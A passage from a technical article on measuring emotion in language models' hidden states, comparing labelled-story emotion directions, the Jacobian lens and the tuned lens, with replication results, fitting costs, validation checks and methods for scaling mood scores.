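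They tested the result on eight human-labelled datasets: English Reddit comments, English tweets, English news headlines, a mixed set of English and Spanish tweets, German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Hindi short stories, Italian social media comments, and French texts for children. The paper counts five languages, but these datasets cover six.

Three tests compared hidden states from human-written and synthetic text. The first measured the cosine between the average hidden states for the same emotion, such as fear, in the two kinds of text. The second measured how well a linear map could turn the human-text hidden states into the synthetic ones, using mean squared error (lower is better). The third tested whether a linear classifier could recover the emotion from human-written text after its hidden states were projected into the synthetic subspace.

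| Model | Cosine, English / other | Mapping error, English / other | Classifier accuracy, English / other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.84 / 0.84 | 1.81 / 1.81 | 0.47 / 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 instruct | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.89 | 0.40 / 0.45 |
| OLMo 2 base | 0.88 / 0.83 | 1.90 / 1.86 | 0.42 / 0.45 |
| OLMo 2 instruct | 0.90 / 0.89 | 1.03 / 0.97 | 0.47 / 0.45 |
| Ministral | 0.94 / 0.93 | 1.73 / 1.69 | 0.39 / 0.45 |

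The cosines are high, and about as high in other languages as in English. But they compare only matching emotions, so we can't tell from them how much lower the cosine would be between real fear and synthetic joy. The mapping errors are hard to interpret on their own because they depend on the scale of each model's hidden states. They also vary widely. For OLMo 2 base in English, the error is 1.90 with a standard deviation of 5.40.

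Classifier accuracy is more informative, since the classifier has to tell emotions apart. With nine equally common labels, guessing would give 0.11, so the averages of 0.39 to 0.47 show a real but moderate signal. On the English and Spanish tweets from EmoEvent, however, accuracy was 0.11 for four of the five models, while Llama 3.1 base reached 0.55 and 0.50. It seems unlikely that only one of the five models represents emotion in tweets, so the low scores may come from mismatched labels or some other technical fault. Without EmoEvent, the English average for Llama 3.1 instruct would be 0.50 instead of 0.40. On the other datasets, accuracy ranged from 0.29 (German plays, Llama 3.1 base) to 0.66 (Italian comments, Ministral).

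The team also checked whether texts that are far apart in the synthetic data are equally far apart in the human data. A ratio of 1 is ideal. Most of the reported averages were between about 0.8 and 1.5, compared with 29 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems used as a contrast. These averages are weaker support than they appear, because they leave out the cases with very high distortion, for which the paper reports only the share of layers affected. For Llama 3.1 instruct, that share was 71% on both the Reddit comments and the German plays. On *stress*, another measure of mismatch between distances, the same model did worse on emotional headlines (0.60) than on the maths problems (0.52). Reichman and colleagues accept that the geometry warps locally, and limit their claim to how the emotions are arranged by direction.

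Their analysis of single neurons needs similar caution. In Llama 3.1 base, an average of 75% of neurons per layer could separate one basic emotion from the rest with an AUROC above 0.9, meaning that the neuron scored a random text with the emotion higher than a random text without it over 90% of the time. For sadness the figure was 98%. They conclude that emotion is spread throughout the network. But they scored each neuron by its highest activation in the text, and a maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens. If the sad rewrites were longer than the others, nearly every neuron could appear to detect sadness.

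### What the data must provide

How many texts a fit needs depends on how different the emotions are. Call the true direction's length L and the typical spread of individual stories around their mean S. Averaging N stories leaves an error of length about S/√N, almost perpendicular to the true direction when the residual stream has thousands of numbers. The cosine between the fitted and true directions is then about

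1 / √(1 + S² / (N L²))

If S is ten times L, 50 stories give a cosine of 0.58 and 1,200 give 0.96. Distinguishing "afraid" from "nervous" takes more stories than distinguishing "afraid" from "happy", because the difference is shorter. A researcher can check for too few stories by splitting them into random halves and fitting a direction to each half. In this example, the cosine between the two directions would be 0.20 for 50 stories and 0.86 for 1,200.

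Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, fitted emotion directions on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using either 50 or 1,200 stories per emotion, then used them to match 12 short scenarios, such as a dog's death, to the emotions they imply. With 50 stories, the right direction scored highest for 6 of the 12 scenarios, and its average rank was 3.17. With 1,200, it scored highest for 9, and its average rank was 1.33, so the misses were close. Yet the directions from the two fits had a cosine similarity of about 0.95. A small set apparently gives roughly the right direction, and the extra stories help separate neighbouring emotions.

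The comparison is confounded because Hong also increased the number of emotions from 30 to 171 and the number of topics from 10 to 100. Some values that the report calls cosines reach 2.0, but a cosine can't exceed 1, so its scores are worth rechecking. The number of emotions also matters. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated Anthropic's method on Gemma 2 27B with 205,200 new stories. The valence axis appeared at every scale tested, but the arousal axis matched human ratings only with all 171 emotions, and only in late layers.

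If topics are unbalanced across emotions, the fitted direction picks up topic as well as emotion. Suppose 60% of the fearful texts take place in hospitals, compared with 10% of all texts. The "afraid" direction then includes half (60% minus 10%) of the shift that a hospital setting causes in the hidden states, and a neutral memo about hospital parking will score as fearful. Testing on topics left out of the fit will also reveal the problem, because accuracy will drop.

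If the labelled texts contain the emotion word, the direction may respond strongly to "afraid" in a dictionary entry and weakly to a character hiding from a burglar. Hollowell's results suggest that banning emotion words from the texts works. When a document contained a direction's own emotion word, the highest reading fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. But for at least 52% of the directions, the highest reading fell on a token that carries no concept of its own, so the highest token doesn't reliably show what a direction measures.

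Someone also has to read the texts, because a model may not write what the prompt asked for. Sofroniew and colleagues read ten stories for each of 30 emotions, 300 in total, but nobody checked the other 141 emotions in this way. If a careful reader finds no errors in 300 random stories, the overall error rate is probably below about 1%. Ten stories are a much weaker check on a single emotion. If 10% of that emotion's stories were wrong, there would still be a 35% chance that the ten included no wrong ones. The reader should ideally guess the emotion before seeing the label, since almost any tense story seems "nervous" to someone who expects it to be.

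Random labelling errors mostly shorten a direction, but consistent errors change where it points. In the worked example, if a quarter of the "afraid" stories were really sad, the cosine between the cleaned "afraid" and "sad" directions would rise from −0.45 to −0.21. If two emotions have more similar directions than expected, and their scores rise and fall together on new text, their stories are worth rereading for labelling errors.

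Finally, the test set should come from a different source than the training stories, because held-out stories by the same writer share that writer's habits. A direction fitted to those habits will score very well on the held-out stories but close to chance on forum posts or real conversations. Another check is to fit on a second writer's stories, as *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) did for two small open models. Results should be reported separately for each test source, because a good average can hide a failure like the one on EmoEvent.

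## Fitting a Jacobian lens

Fitting a Jacobian lens, or J-lens, means estimating a matrix for each layer that represents the layer's average effect on the model's final hidden states. This requires no labelled stories.

### From a small change to a matrix

Suppose we add a small vector δ to h_l,t, the hidden state at layer l and position t, while the model processes a text. This changes the final hidden state at position t and, through attention in the remaining layers, can also change the final hidden states at later positions. Earlier positions stay the same, because each position in a language model attends only to itself and the positions before it.

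If δ is small enough, the final hidden state at a later position t′ changes by approximately K δ, where K is the *Jacobian*:

K = ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

K is a matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is how much number i of the final state changes per unit change in number j of the earlier state. In a model with 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, K has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Every pair of positions in every text has its own K.

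The J-lens replaces all of these with one average per layer:

J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t], for t′ at or after t

Here E means the average over source positions t, target positions t′ and prompts. To read a hidden state, we multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own output steps:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

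The rescaling step, norm, barely complicates the scores. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for a common type of model. Before the softmax, a word's score is the dot product of h_l with a fixed direction for that word, divided by a number that is the same for every word. The ranking therefore depends only on the dot products, and a researcher can compute the direction for "afraid" once and reuse it. The direction should include the norm's learned gains, which scale some components more than others. The usual definition of a J-lens vector, a row of W_U J_l, leaves them out.

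The derivation has one gap, because K describes the effect of a small change but the lens multiplies the whole hidden state by J_l. A first-order approximation would also need a constant term, the final state at some reference point, which the lens omits. Whatever the hidden states have in common across all texts also passes through J_l, so it can rank the same words just as high on a recipe as on a frightening passage.

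### What averaging removes

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains why the Jacobian is averaged over many prompts. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with its particular use of the concept in that prompt. Averaging keeps the effects that recur and tends to cancel those whose direction varies between prompts.

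In an invented model, the residual stream has two numbers and the vocabulary has two words, "afraid" with unembedding row (1, 0) and "door" with row (0, 1). At a middle layer, the second number encodes fear. In a ghost story, more fear makes the model more likely to say "afraid", but also "door", because the hero is about to run. In a scene about a patient who can't leave her hospital bed, more fear makes "door" less likely. The Jacobians, written row by row, are

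- ghost story: (0, 1.2), (1, 0.8)
- hospital: (0, 0.8), (1, −0.8)
- average: (0, 1), (1, 0)

The effect of fear on "door" was 0.8 in one context and −0.8 in the other, so it vanishes from the average. The effect on "afraid" survives. Now take a middle-layer hidden state of (1, 3) from some new text. The word scores before rescaling are:

| Matrix applied | "afraid" | "door" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (logit lens) | 1 | 3 |
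| Ghost story only | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Hospital only | 2.4 | −1.4 |
| Average (J-lens) | 3 | 1 |

The logit lens picks the wrong word because the later layers swap the two coordinates. The ghost-story matrix gives the two words almost equal scores, which reflects that story's plot more than the new text. The average matrix gives (3, 1), which rescales to about (1.34, 0.45), and the softmax then assigns "afraid" a probability of 71%. The direction for "afraid" at this layer is the first row of the average matrix, (0, 1), and its dot product with (1, 3) is 3, as in the table.

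Prompt-specific effects cancel well only if the prompts are varied. If nearly all of them were ghost stories, the lens's readout of fear would include running for the door.

### Running the fit

Computing the average doesn't require a separate calculation for each pair of positions. Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers use to train neural networks, gives the derivative of one number with respect to every hidden state in the model at once. The procedure for one prompt is:

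1. Run the model on the prompt and store the computation.
2. Choose one of the d numbers in the final hidden state and add up its values over all positions.
3. Backpropagate from that sum. This gives one row of the Jacobian for each source position, at every layer.
4. Average the row over the source positions.
5. Repeat for the remaining d − 1 numbers.

The last step is to average the matrices over prompts. The fit needs d backward passes per prompt, but a GPU can run many of them in one batch.

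This procedure sums over target positions, while the formula averages over them. *REVEAL* (2026), a paper on the hidden states of AI agents, uses the sum in its definition, as the code does. For prompts of equal length, the two differ only by a constant factor, which the norm step removes. A 128-token prompt has 8,256 pairs of positions, so the sum is 64.5 times the average over pairs. The difference matters when someone skips the norm and compares raw dot products between two lenses, or fits on prompts of very different lengths, since the sum gives longer prompts more weight.

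Anthropic fits its lenses on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. According to the README of *jacobian-lens*, the company's reference code, about 100 prompts are enough for a usable lens. In Anthropic's tests, a lens fitted on as few as 10 prompts beat the logit lens at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, and adding more prompts improved the results modestly.

Fitting a lens to a large model can take hundreds of GPU-hours. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* documents a public lens for Inkling, a Thinking Machines model with about 950 billion parameters and a residual stream 6,144 numbers wide. With batches of 64, each prompt needed 6,144 / 64 = 96 backward passes, which took about 526 seconds on a machine with eight H200 GPUs. Two such machines ran for 18.6 hours, or roughly 300 GPU-hours in total, and each machine processed 125 prompts. At the same rate, 1,000 prompts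 would take about 1,200 GPU-hours. The finished lens has 65 matrices with 37.7 million entries each, and takes up nearly 10 gigabytes in 32-bit precision.

Fitting a lens takes far less computation for a small model. The collection *jspace-lenses* includes one for DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, which its author fitted overnight on a laptop, using 40 prompts at about nine minutes each. *U-Space* notes that once the matrices are fitted, they can be used for every task on that version of the model.

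The earliest layer a researcher wants to read determines how much compute the fit takes. Backpropagation to that layer passes through all the later ones, so fitting their matrices too adds little compute. Early layers are also noisier. In one set of measurements on GPT-2 medium, the error fell as the inverse square root of the number of prompts, but it was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many prompts for the same precision. A mood study can usually skip the first third of a model's layers, because J-lens readings there are mostly noise.

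### Settings that change the result

Two people can follow the same formula and get different lenses. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four wrong attempts to match a published lens, all of which returned plausible numbers. One error was recording the hidden state entering a layer instead of the one leaving it. The resulting lens had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published one, and a difference that small looks like ordinary noise. The corrected code reached 0.998.

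Public lenses also differ on purpose. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* describes another fit that follows Anthropic's reference code, with quite different settings from the Olmo one:

| Setting | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 25 documents from the Pile | 1,000 prompts from FineWeb |
| Target layer | Second to last | Last |
| First positions skipped | 4 | 16 |

The *target layer* is the one whose hidden states count as "final". Although the formula refers to the final layer, Anthropic's default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the second-to-last. The team found that including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readings, perhaps because that layer is specialised for calibrating next-token predictions. The ready-made lenses on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, use the last layer, according to *jacobian lens*, a model page with alternative fits.

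Skipping the first positions matters because hidden states there are often abnormally large and can dominate the average. On GPT-2 small, one experimenter raised the number of skipped positions from 0 to 16 and then 32. In early-layer lenses, the typical rank of the model's own predicted token improved from 8,320 to 1,937 and then 408 (0 is perfect). Anthropic tried skipping the first several tokens on Sonnet 4.5 and saw no meaningful improvement, so the best number to skip seems to depend on the model.

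The last position in a prompt has no positions after it, so its Jacobian contains only its effect on itself, which is close to the identity. Including this position makes the lens slightly more like the logit lens, so the Olmo fit leaves it out. The fit also averages within each prompt before averaging across prompts, because pooling all positions would give long documents more weight.

The choice of text seems less critical, at least for finding intermediate steps in puzzles. Anthropic restricted the kinds of text in the corpus and found no meaningful gain, but those tests did not cover emotions. Several public lenses are fitted on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles that contain little first-person feeling and no conversations with an assistant. A researcher who plans to read moods in chat could fit a second lens on dialogues and check whether the readout of emotion words changes.

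Some fits change the estimator. A lens for Qwen2.5 7B, in a separate collection also called *jspace-lenses*, uses 32 random projections instead of computing all 3,584 rows of the Jacobian exactly. This should take much less compute per prompt, but it adds sampling noise. Anthropic also tried holding the attention pattern fixed during backpropagation, so that the Jacobian includes the information that attention moves but not changes in the pattern. This variant sometimes increased the effect of interventions on the model's output.

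A lens fits only one *checkpoint*, or saved version of the model. For Olmo 3, lenses from two separate samples of 25 prompts had a similarity of 0.987 on the same checkpoint. Between checkpoints 1,814 steps apart in late training, the similarity fell to 0.974, a larger difference than sampling alone produced. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so it is good practice to record the precise revision, as *jspace lenses*, a set of fits for five open models, does. A lens for the base model may also be inaccurate for the chat version.

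### Checking the implementation

A faulty lens can look fine, so it needs tests with known answers. The simplest test replaces J_l with the identity matrix, after which the output must match the logit lens exactly. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation for Apple computers, passed with a difference of zero on four Qwen and Gemma models. This test checks the norm and unembedding steps, which vary between model families, but it does not check the fitted matrix. A companion test does this by computing the Jacobian from the target layer to itself, which must be the identity, up to the constant from averaging.

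We check the derivatives with *finite differences*. We run the model twice, once with a small step εv added to the hidden states and once with it subtracted. The difference between the two results, divided by 2ε, should match the Jacobian multiplied by v. *JLence* found errors of 0.5 to 2.1%. The test also ruled out a known fault on Apple hardware, in which the software returns a Jacobian of zeros without warning.

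The step size ε has to be small enough that the model's curvature doesn't distort the comparison, but large enough that rounding errors don't distort the difference between two nearly equal numbers. On Gemma 2 9B, the error was 0.5% with a step of 0.1, 7% with 0.01 and 33% with 0.001, so someone who ran only the smallest step would wrongly conclude that the lens was broken.

A third test is to fit a lens on each half of the corpus and compare the two lenses. For Inkling, their median similarity was 0.997 on *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a measure of how closely the geometry of two sets of vectors matches. CKA ignores rotations, though, so a high value doesn't guarantee that both lenses return the same words. Comparing their top-ranked words on a few hundred hidden states would test this more directly.

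Plain cosine similarity makes almost any two lenses look alike, because each layer adds to the residual stream and so every Jacobian contains a large identity component. In the Olmo project, the lenses of a randomly initialised model and the fully trained model had a cosine similarity of 0.509, which fell to 0.008 after the identity component was subtracted. Split-half comparisons need the same subtraction, or they will overstate the agreement between the halves.

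These tests show that the matrix is the average derivative and that the code applies it correctly, but none of them uses an emotional text. A perfectly computed lens may rank "afraid" first because a character is hiding from a burglar, because the user is asking what the word means, or because the model is about to write "I'm afraid I can't help with that". Lenses fitted on two halves of the corpus would agree in all three cases. Finding out whether a high score for "afraid" goes with fear requires testing the lens on texts whose emotion is known, and even a perfectly fitted lens could fail that test.

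### Comparison with the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues had already proposed a correction to the logit lens in 2023. Their *tuned lens* also has a matrix for each layer, plus a constant vector:

tuned(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Training adjusts A_l and b_l to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's actual next-token prediction, using the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The J-lens, by contrast, is not fitted to match that prediction. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial chapter, points out that matching the next token as closely as possible is a different goal from getting the best view of an intermediate layer.

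One of Anthropic's test prompts requires the model to think of Mars to answer "red". In the middle layers, the J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, with "Mars" ranked below it at some layers. The logit lens returned only fragments such as "vah" before the 58% point, then found "Mars" and "red" in the later layers.

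*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the expected output. A lens succeeds if it ranks the concept highly at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two and a substantial lead on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on two kinds of prompt. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

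The test favours the J-lens somewhat, since its inventors chose the prompts and made sure every intermediate concept was a single token. But *JLence* found a similar pattern with its own code. On a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first in Gemma 2 9B at layer 25 of 42, six layers before the logit lens did. In Qwen2.5 7B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st around layers 8 to 10, while the logit lens ranked it tens of thousands of places down until about layer 22.

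Anthropic found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and the lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens only because of its constant term, b_l. Since b_l is the same for every text, the tuned lens was mostly predicting common tokens there without using the hidden state.

When used to read mood, a tuned lens may reflect the reply the model is preparing and miss the processing that led to it. If a user writes something threatening and the model prepares a calm answer, a lens that predicts the final output from earlier layers may return calm words at every layer. This could be useful for studying the reply's tone, but not for finding an alarmed assessment that never reaches the text.

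### The failed replication on GPT-2

An independent experimenter compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium, and the J-lens did worse at almost every layer. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top choice for the next token on 60 held-out prompts. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens was worse at all 11 layers. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. On GPT-2 medium, the experimenter reports that the J-lens won at one of 23 layers, but the ranks given for that layer are 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, so the J-lens at best tied.

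As far as the usual tests show, the code did not cause the problem. With an identity matrix, it reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched finite differences to within about one part in a million. The first fit used only 30 sequences, but refitting with 150 changed little.

The metric is a better explanation for the GPT-2 result. It measures agreement with the next token, which is what the tuned lens is trained to optimise. Anthropic reports that the J-lens does worst of the three lenses on this measure in Sonnet 4.5, behind even the logit lens through most of the model. A lens scores lower if it returns an intermediate concept such as "Mars" when the model is about to say "red". The GPT-2 experiment didn't test for intermediate concepts, so its result doesn't show that the J-lens fails to recover them.

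The experiment's results for later tokens are harder to dismiss. The J-lens is supposed to capture what the model is disposed to say later as well as next, so the experimenter also scored the tokens one to five places further on. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically gave these tokens thousands of times less probability than the logit lens did. On GPT-2 medium, its disadvantage grew with distance. One would still expect the J-lens to have some advantage on later tokens, even though a disposition to say a word across many contexts isn't a prediction about any one text.

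Model size may be part of the reason. *JLence* measured how often each lens's top word matched the model's own. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the logit lens did as well as the J-lens or better in the middle layers. On the 7B version, the J-lens matched more often at layer 19, at 11% compared with 3% for the logit lens. The larger model therefore reverses the GPT-2 result even on a next-token metric, which also fits poorly with Anthropic's ranking for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 may also be unusual, because the logit lens works particularly well on it.

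Separate measurements on GPT-2 medium suggest a mechanism. The strongest directions in the fitted matrix amplified their input about ten times as much as the residual stream's ordinary pass-through, and they favoured grammar and punctuation over meaning. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_l, which in effect mixes in some of the logit lens, improved agreement with the next token at every layer. At layer 12, agreement was 0.294 for the mixture and 0.275 for the logit lens.

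In the GPT-2 experiment, the lens also appeared to succeed when the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l, coming out ahead at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top token was always one of the same nine, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well by predicting them whatever the text. Anyone reading moods from a small model should also run the logit lens and look at the actual words, because a lens with this fault would give much the same mood reading for every text.

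### Why an average derivative yields meaningful words

It isn't obvious that this method should work, because each Jacobian holds only near one hidden state and an average of many may resemble none of them. In a public review that Anthropic requested, an outside interpretability researcher argues that it might work because a model needs intermediate results to answer a question with several steps, and these have to be in the residual stream for later layers to use them. If many parts of the model produce and use the concept of basketball, it is efficient for them to share one direction for it, much as parts of a computer program share a variable.

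The reviewer illustrates the link between concepts and words with a text that mentions Michael Jordan. The model retrieves "basketball" at the name, whether or not a question about his sport follows. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next token but quite likely to come up later, so averaged over many texts, strengthening the concept makes the word more likely at some later position. This would explain why the later positions matter. The reviewer notes that on Anthropic's tests, versions of the lens that use only the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens.

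The review also explains why derivatives might work better than ordinary regression. Regression estimates the typical final state when the hidden state represents basketball, which includes everything the later layers compute from that representation. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off much further processing, so it stays closer to what the hidden state already contains.

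Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give an account that brings the two methods back together. They treat the later layers as a function f that takes a hidden state h to the average of the final states that follow. The best straight-line fit to f, in the sense of least squares, has the slope

W* = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov is the covariance. By a result known as Stein's lemma, the average Jacobian of f equals W* exactly if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve. The J-lens would then be the best linear predictor of the coming final states, apart from the missing constant term.

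The average derivative can differ from the least-squares slope when the inputs are not normally distributed. For example, let f(h) = h³, whose derivative is 3h². If h has a standard normal distribution, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. If h is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3, but the least-squares slope is 1.

Real hidden states are not Gaussian. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) note that they have heavy tails and a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the resulting error and find that on Qwen3-8B it shrinks towards the last layers, which fits the poor readings in early layers. The tuned lens skips ahead to the answer and the J-lens doesn't, which is also evidence against averaging derivatives being nearly the same as regression.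 The comparison isn't exact, because the tuned lens is fitted to the next token only.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. When they refitted the lens using only the strongest 20% of pairs, the known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words at 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 18.7. The gain was uneven, and the count fell slightly on multi-step questions. The count also doesn't penalize a concept for appearing where it doesn't belong. They describe the work as in progress.

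Ostrow and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't need a Gaussian. How strongly the average matrix responds to a direction is the product of three quantities:

- the average size of the direction's effect on later states
- how steady that effect is from one later position to the next
- how consistent it is across contexts

A direction that does badly on any of the three is nearly absent from the lens. The theory correctly predicted how the lens would respond in a small artificial task, for both an ideal statistical model and a trained transformer.

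No one has applied this theory to emotions, but it suggests that the lens would pick up the general tone of a passage more strongly than an emotion that lasts only a word or two. Ostrow and colleagues give the overall topic of a document as an example of something steady across positions, and general tone is probably similar. An emotion whose effect depends on the context would also come through more weakly, as when a sarcastic frame turns "wonderful" into a complaint. The theory also implies that the lens can pick out directions that explain very little of the variation in hidden states, so the small share that J-lens directions explain is not evidence that they are unimportant.

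Stein's lemma also connects the J-lens with the labelled directions of the other family. The J-lens can't represent words that span several tokens, so Anthropic tried a *template lens* for them. Claude wrote short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words without using the word. The team averaged the hidden states at the end of each word's passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and multiplied the result by the inverse covariance. Apart from that last step, this is a difference of means, like the "afraid" direction from labelled stories. By Stein's lemma, the template lens would approximate the J-lens if hidden states were Gaussian. The two lenses did about equally well on single-token concepts, though the template lens sometimes skipped ahead, as the tuned lens does.

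The reviewer expects the J-lens to miss concepts that match no single token. They also expect it to sometimes return words for concepts that aren't there, because averaging over general text is a crude way to find a direction. They accept that the method works to some extent, since their team reproduced several of Anthropic's findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on just 25 prompts. They recommend the lens for suggesting hypotheses but are less convinced that it can confirm them. By that standard, "panic" in a lens reading is a reason to look for fear in the model by some other method.

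## Turning a reading into a mood score and a trace

A fitted direction gives one number per token and layer, and a lens gives a ranked list of words. To turn either into a mood score, a researcher has to decide what number is high, which words to count, which layers to read and how many tokens to average over. Different choices can make the same hidden states look calm or distressed.

### Colouring each token by its strongest emotion

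A public demonstration on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, colours each token to show one of seven emotions: joy, love, sadness, surprise, disgust, fear or anger.

Its developers used contrasting system prompts to fit a direction for each emotion. The model answered 20 questions under five prompts that called for the emotion and five that called for its opposite, which gave 100 replies on each side. The developers took the difference between the two sides' means, removed whatever each direction shared with the other six, and picked one layer per emotion. They then computed the cosine between each direction and each token's hidden state. The emotion with the highest cosine sets the colour.

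They also counted how many tokens each emotion scored highest on for different kinds of prompt. The counts were similar for maths and coding. Sadness scored highest on far more tokens in poetry, and JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, raised the counts for both fear and joy.

That last result is hard to interpret because the colour shows only which emotion scored highest. If joy scores 0.051 and fear 0.050, the token gets joy's colour, just as it would if joy scored 0.30 and fear zero. Even a token with seven negative cosines gets the colour of the least negative one, so a line of computer code can look as emotional as a eulogy. The shares also add up to 100%, so fear's share can rise just because sadness scores fell.

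A more informative plot would show all seven readings as separate lines and leave a token uncoloured when none is unusually high. Deciding whether a reading is unusually high requires knowing its usual value.

### Setting a baseline and a scale

A researcher can use either the dot product or the cosine as the raw reading. Hidden states vary in length between tokens and usually get longer in later layers, so one abnormally long state can dominate an average of dot products but not an average of cosines.

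But the length also reflects everything else in the hidden state. Suppose two states of lengths 20 and 40 each have a dot product of 2 with the "afraid" direction. Their cosines are 0.10 and 0.05, although both contain the same amount of the fear pattern. Still, most current models rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, which is a reason to prefer the cosine. I would compute both scores and, if they rank the test passages differently, check the lengths of the hidden states.

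Neither number means much by itself. Anthropic's plot of emotion readings for Claude uses a colour scale for cosines that runs only from −0.10 to 0.10. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* repeats the test on Llama 3.1 8B and uses a different range because Llama's cosines are larger. A cosine of 0.08 could therefore be high for one model and ordinary for another.

The remedy is to run the readout on neutral text first. For each emotion, we compute the mean m and the standard deviation s of the neutral readings, then convert a new reading x to

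z = (x − m) / s

Subtracting m makes zero mean "the same as in neutral text" rather than "the same as in the average emotional story". Dividing by s puts emotions with different amounts of ordinary variation on one scale. In this invented example, the order of the emotions reverses:

| Emotion | Cosine | Neutral mean | Neutral spread | Scaled score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loving | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
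| Calm | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Afraid | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.0 |

A mood ring would colour this token "loving", although "loving" is almost at its usual level and "afraid" is far above its own.

The neutral readings should come from the same place in the text as the new ones. In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, all 12 emotional prompts activated the "loving" direction at the colon before Claude's reply. A high "loving" reading there is therefore informative only if it exceeds the reading at the same colon after a neutral prompt, such as a question about spreadsheets.

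A scaled score of 4 means that the reading is unusual for neutral text, and doesn't by itself mean intense fear. If neutral text hardly moves the "afraid" reading, s is small and even mild worry will score highly. Dividing by the spread across emotional texts would measure intensity better. High scores also occur by chance when there are many readings. For example, 171 emotions over 500 tokens give 85,500 scores. If these followed a bell curve, about 115 would exceed 3 on neutral text.

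### Emotions whose directions overlap

Scaling doesn't separate emotions that have similar directions. *Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, reports a cosine similarity of 0.974 between "afraid" and "scared", and 0.966 between "grateful" and "thankful". Two scores from such a pair are nearly the same measurement, so they shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

The developers of the Qwen demonstration dealt with overlap by removing from each direction its projection onto the space spanned by the other six. This makes the remainder perpendicular to all the other original directions. Suppose "afraid" is (1, 0) and "nervous" is (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is 0.8. Removing the "nervous" part from "afraid" leaves

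(1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

which is (0.6, −0.8) at length 1. The same step turns "nervous" into (0, 1).

| Hidden state | Afraid, original | Nervous, original | Afraid, cleaned | Nervous, cleaned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), afraid only | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| (1.8, 0.6), both equally | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The cleaned directions correctly separate the two states, but they no longer capture what fear and nervousness have in common, which is much of what makes a passage frightening. They also have a cosine of −0.8 with each other, so random variation that raises one score will tend to lower the other. A trace may then seem to show fear falling and nervousness rising when neither has changed.

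The problem gets worse as the overlap grows. At a cosine of 0.974, removing the "scared" direction from the "afraid" direction leaves only 23% of the length of "afraid", and much of that may be error from the fit. Regression has the same problem when two predictors are nearly identical, and the cleaned scores are, up to a scale factor, the coefficients from a regression of the hidden state on all the directions.

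Merging near-synonyms usually gives a better mood score than trying to separate them. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted their 171 directions into ten clusters, such as one with joy, excitement and elation and another with sadness, grief and melancholy. Averaging the scaled scores within each cluster gives ten numbers that are easier to tell apart. To study how fear differs from nervousness, researchers can subtract one direction from the other, and they need test texts that vary one emotion without the other.

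Summarising everything as valence and arousal also avoids the overlap, but the axes may not transfer to another model. In *Gemotions*, the largest axis followed valence, but the second largest separated hostile and stubborn dispositions from peaceful ones and didn't clearly match arousal.

### Counting words from a lens

With a lens, the score depends on which words appear near the top of its list. One independent study built a valence metric this way for Gemma 3 4B to compare the model's internal readings with its self-reports. The study calls it a J-space metric, though it is calculated directly from the J-lens's ranked words.

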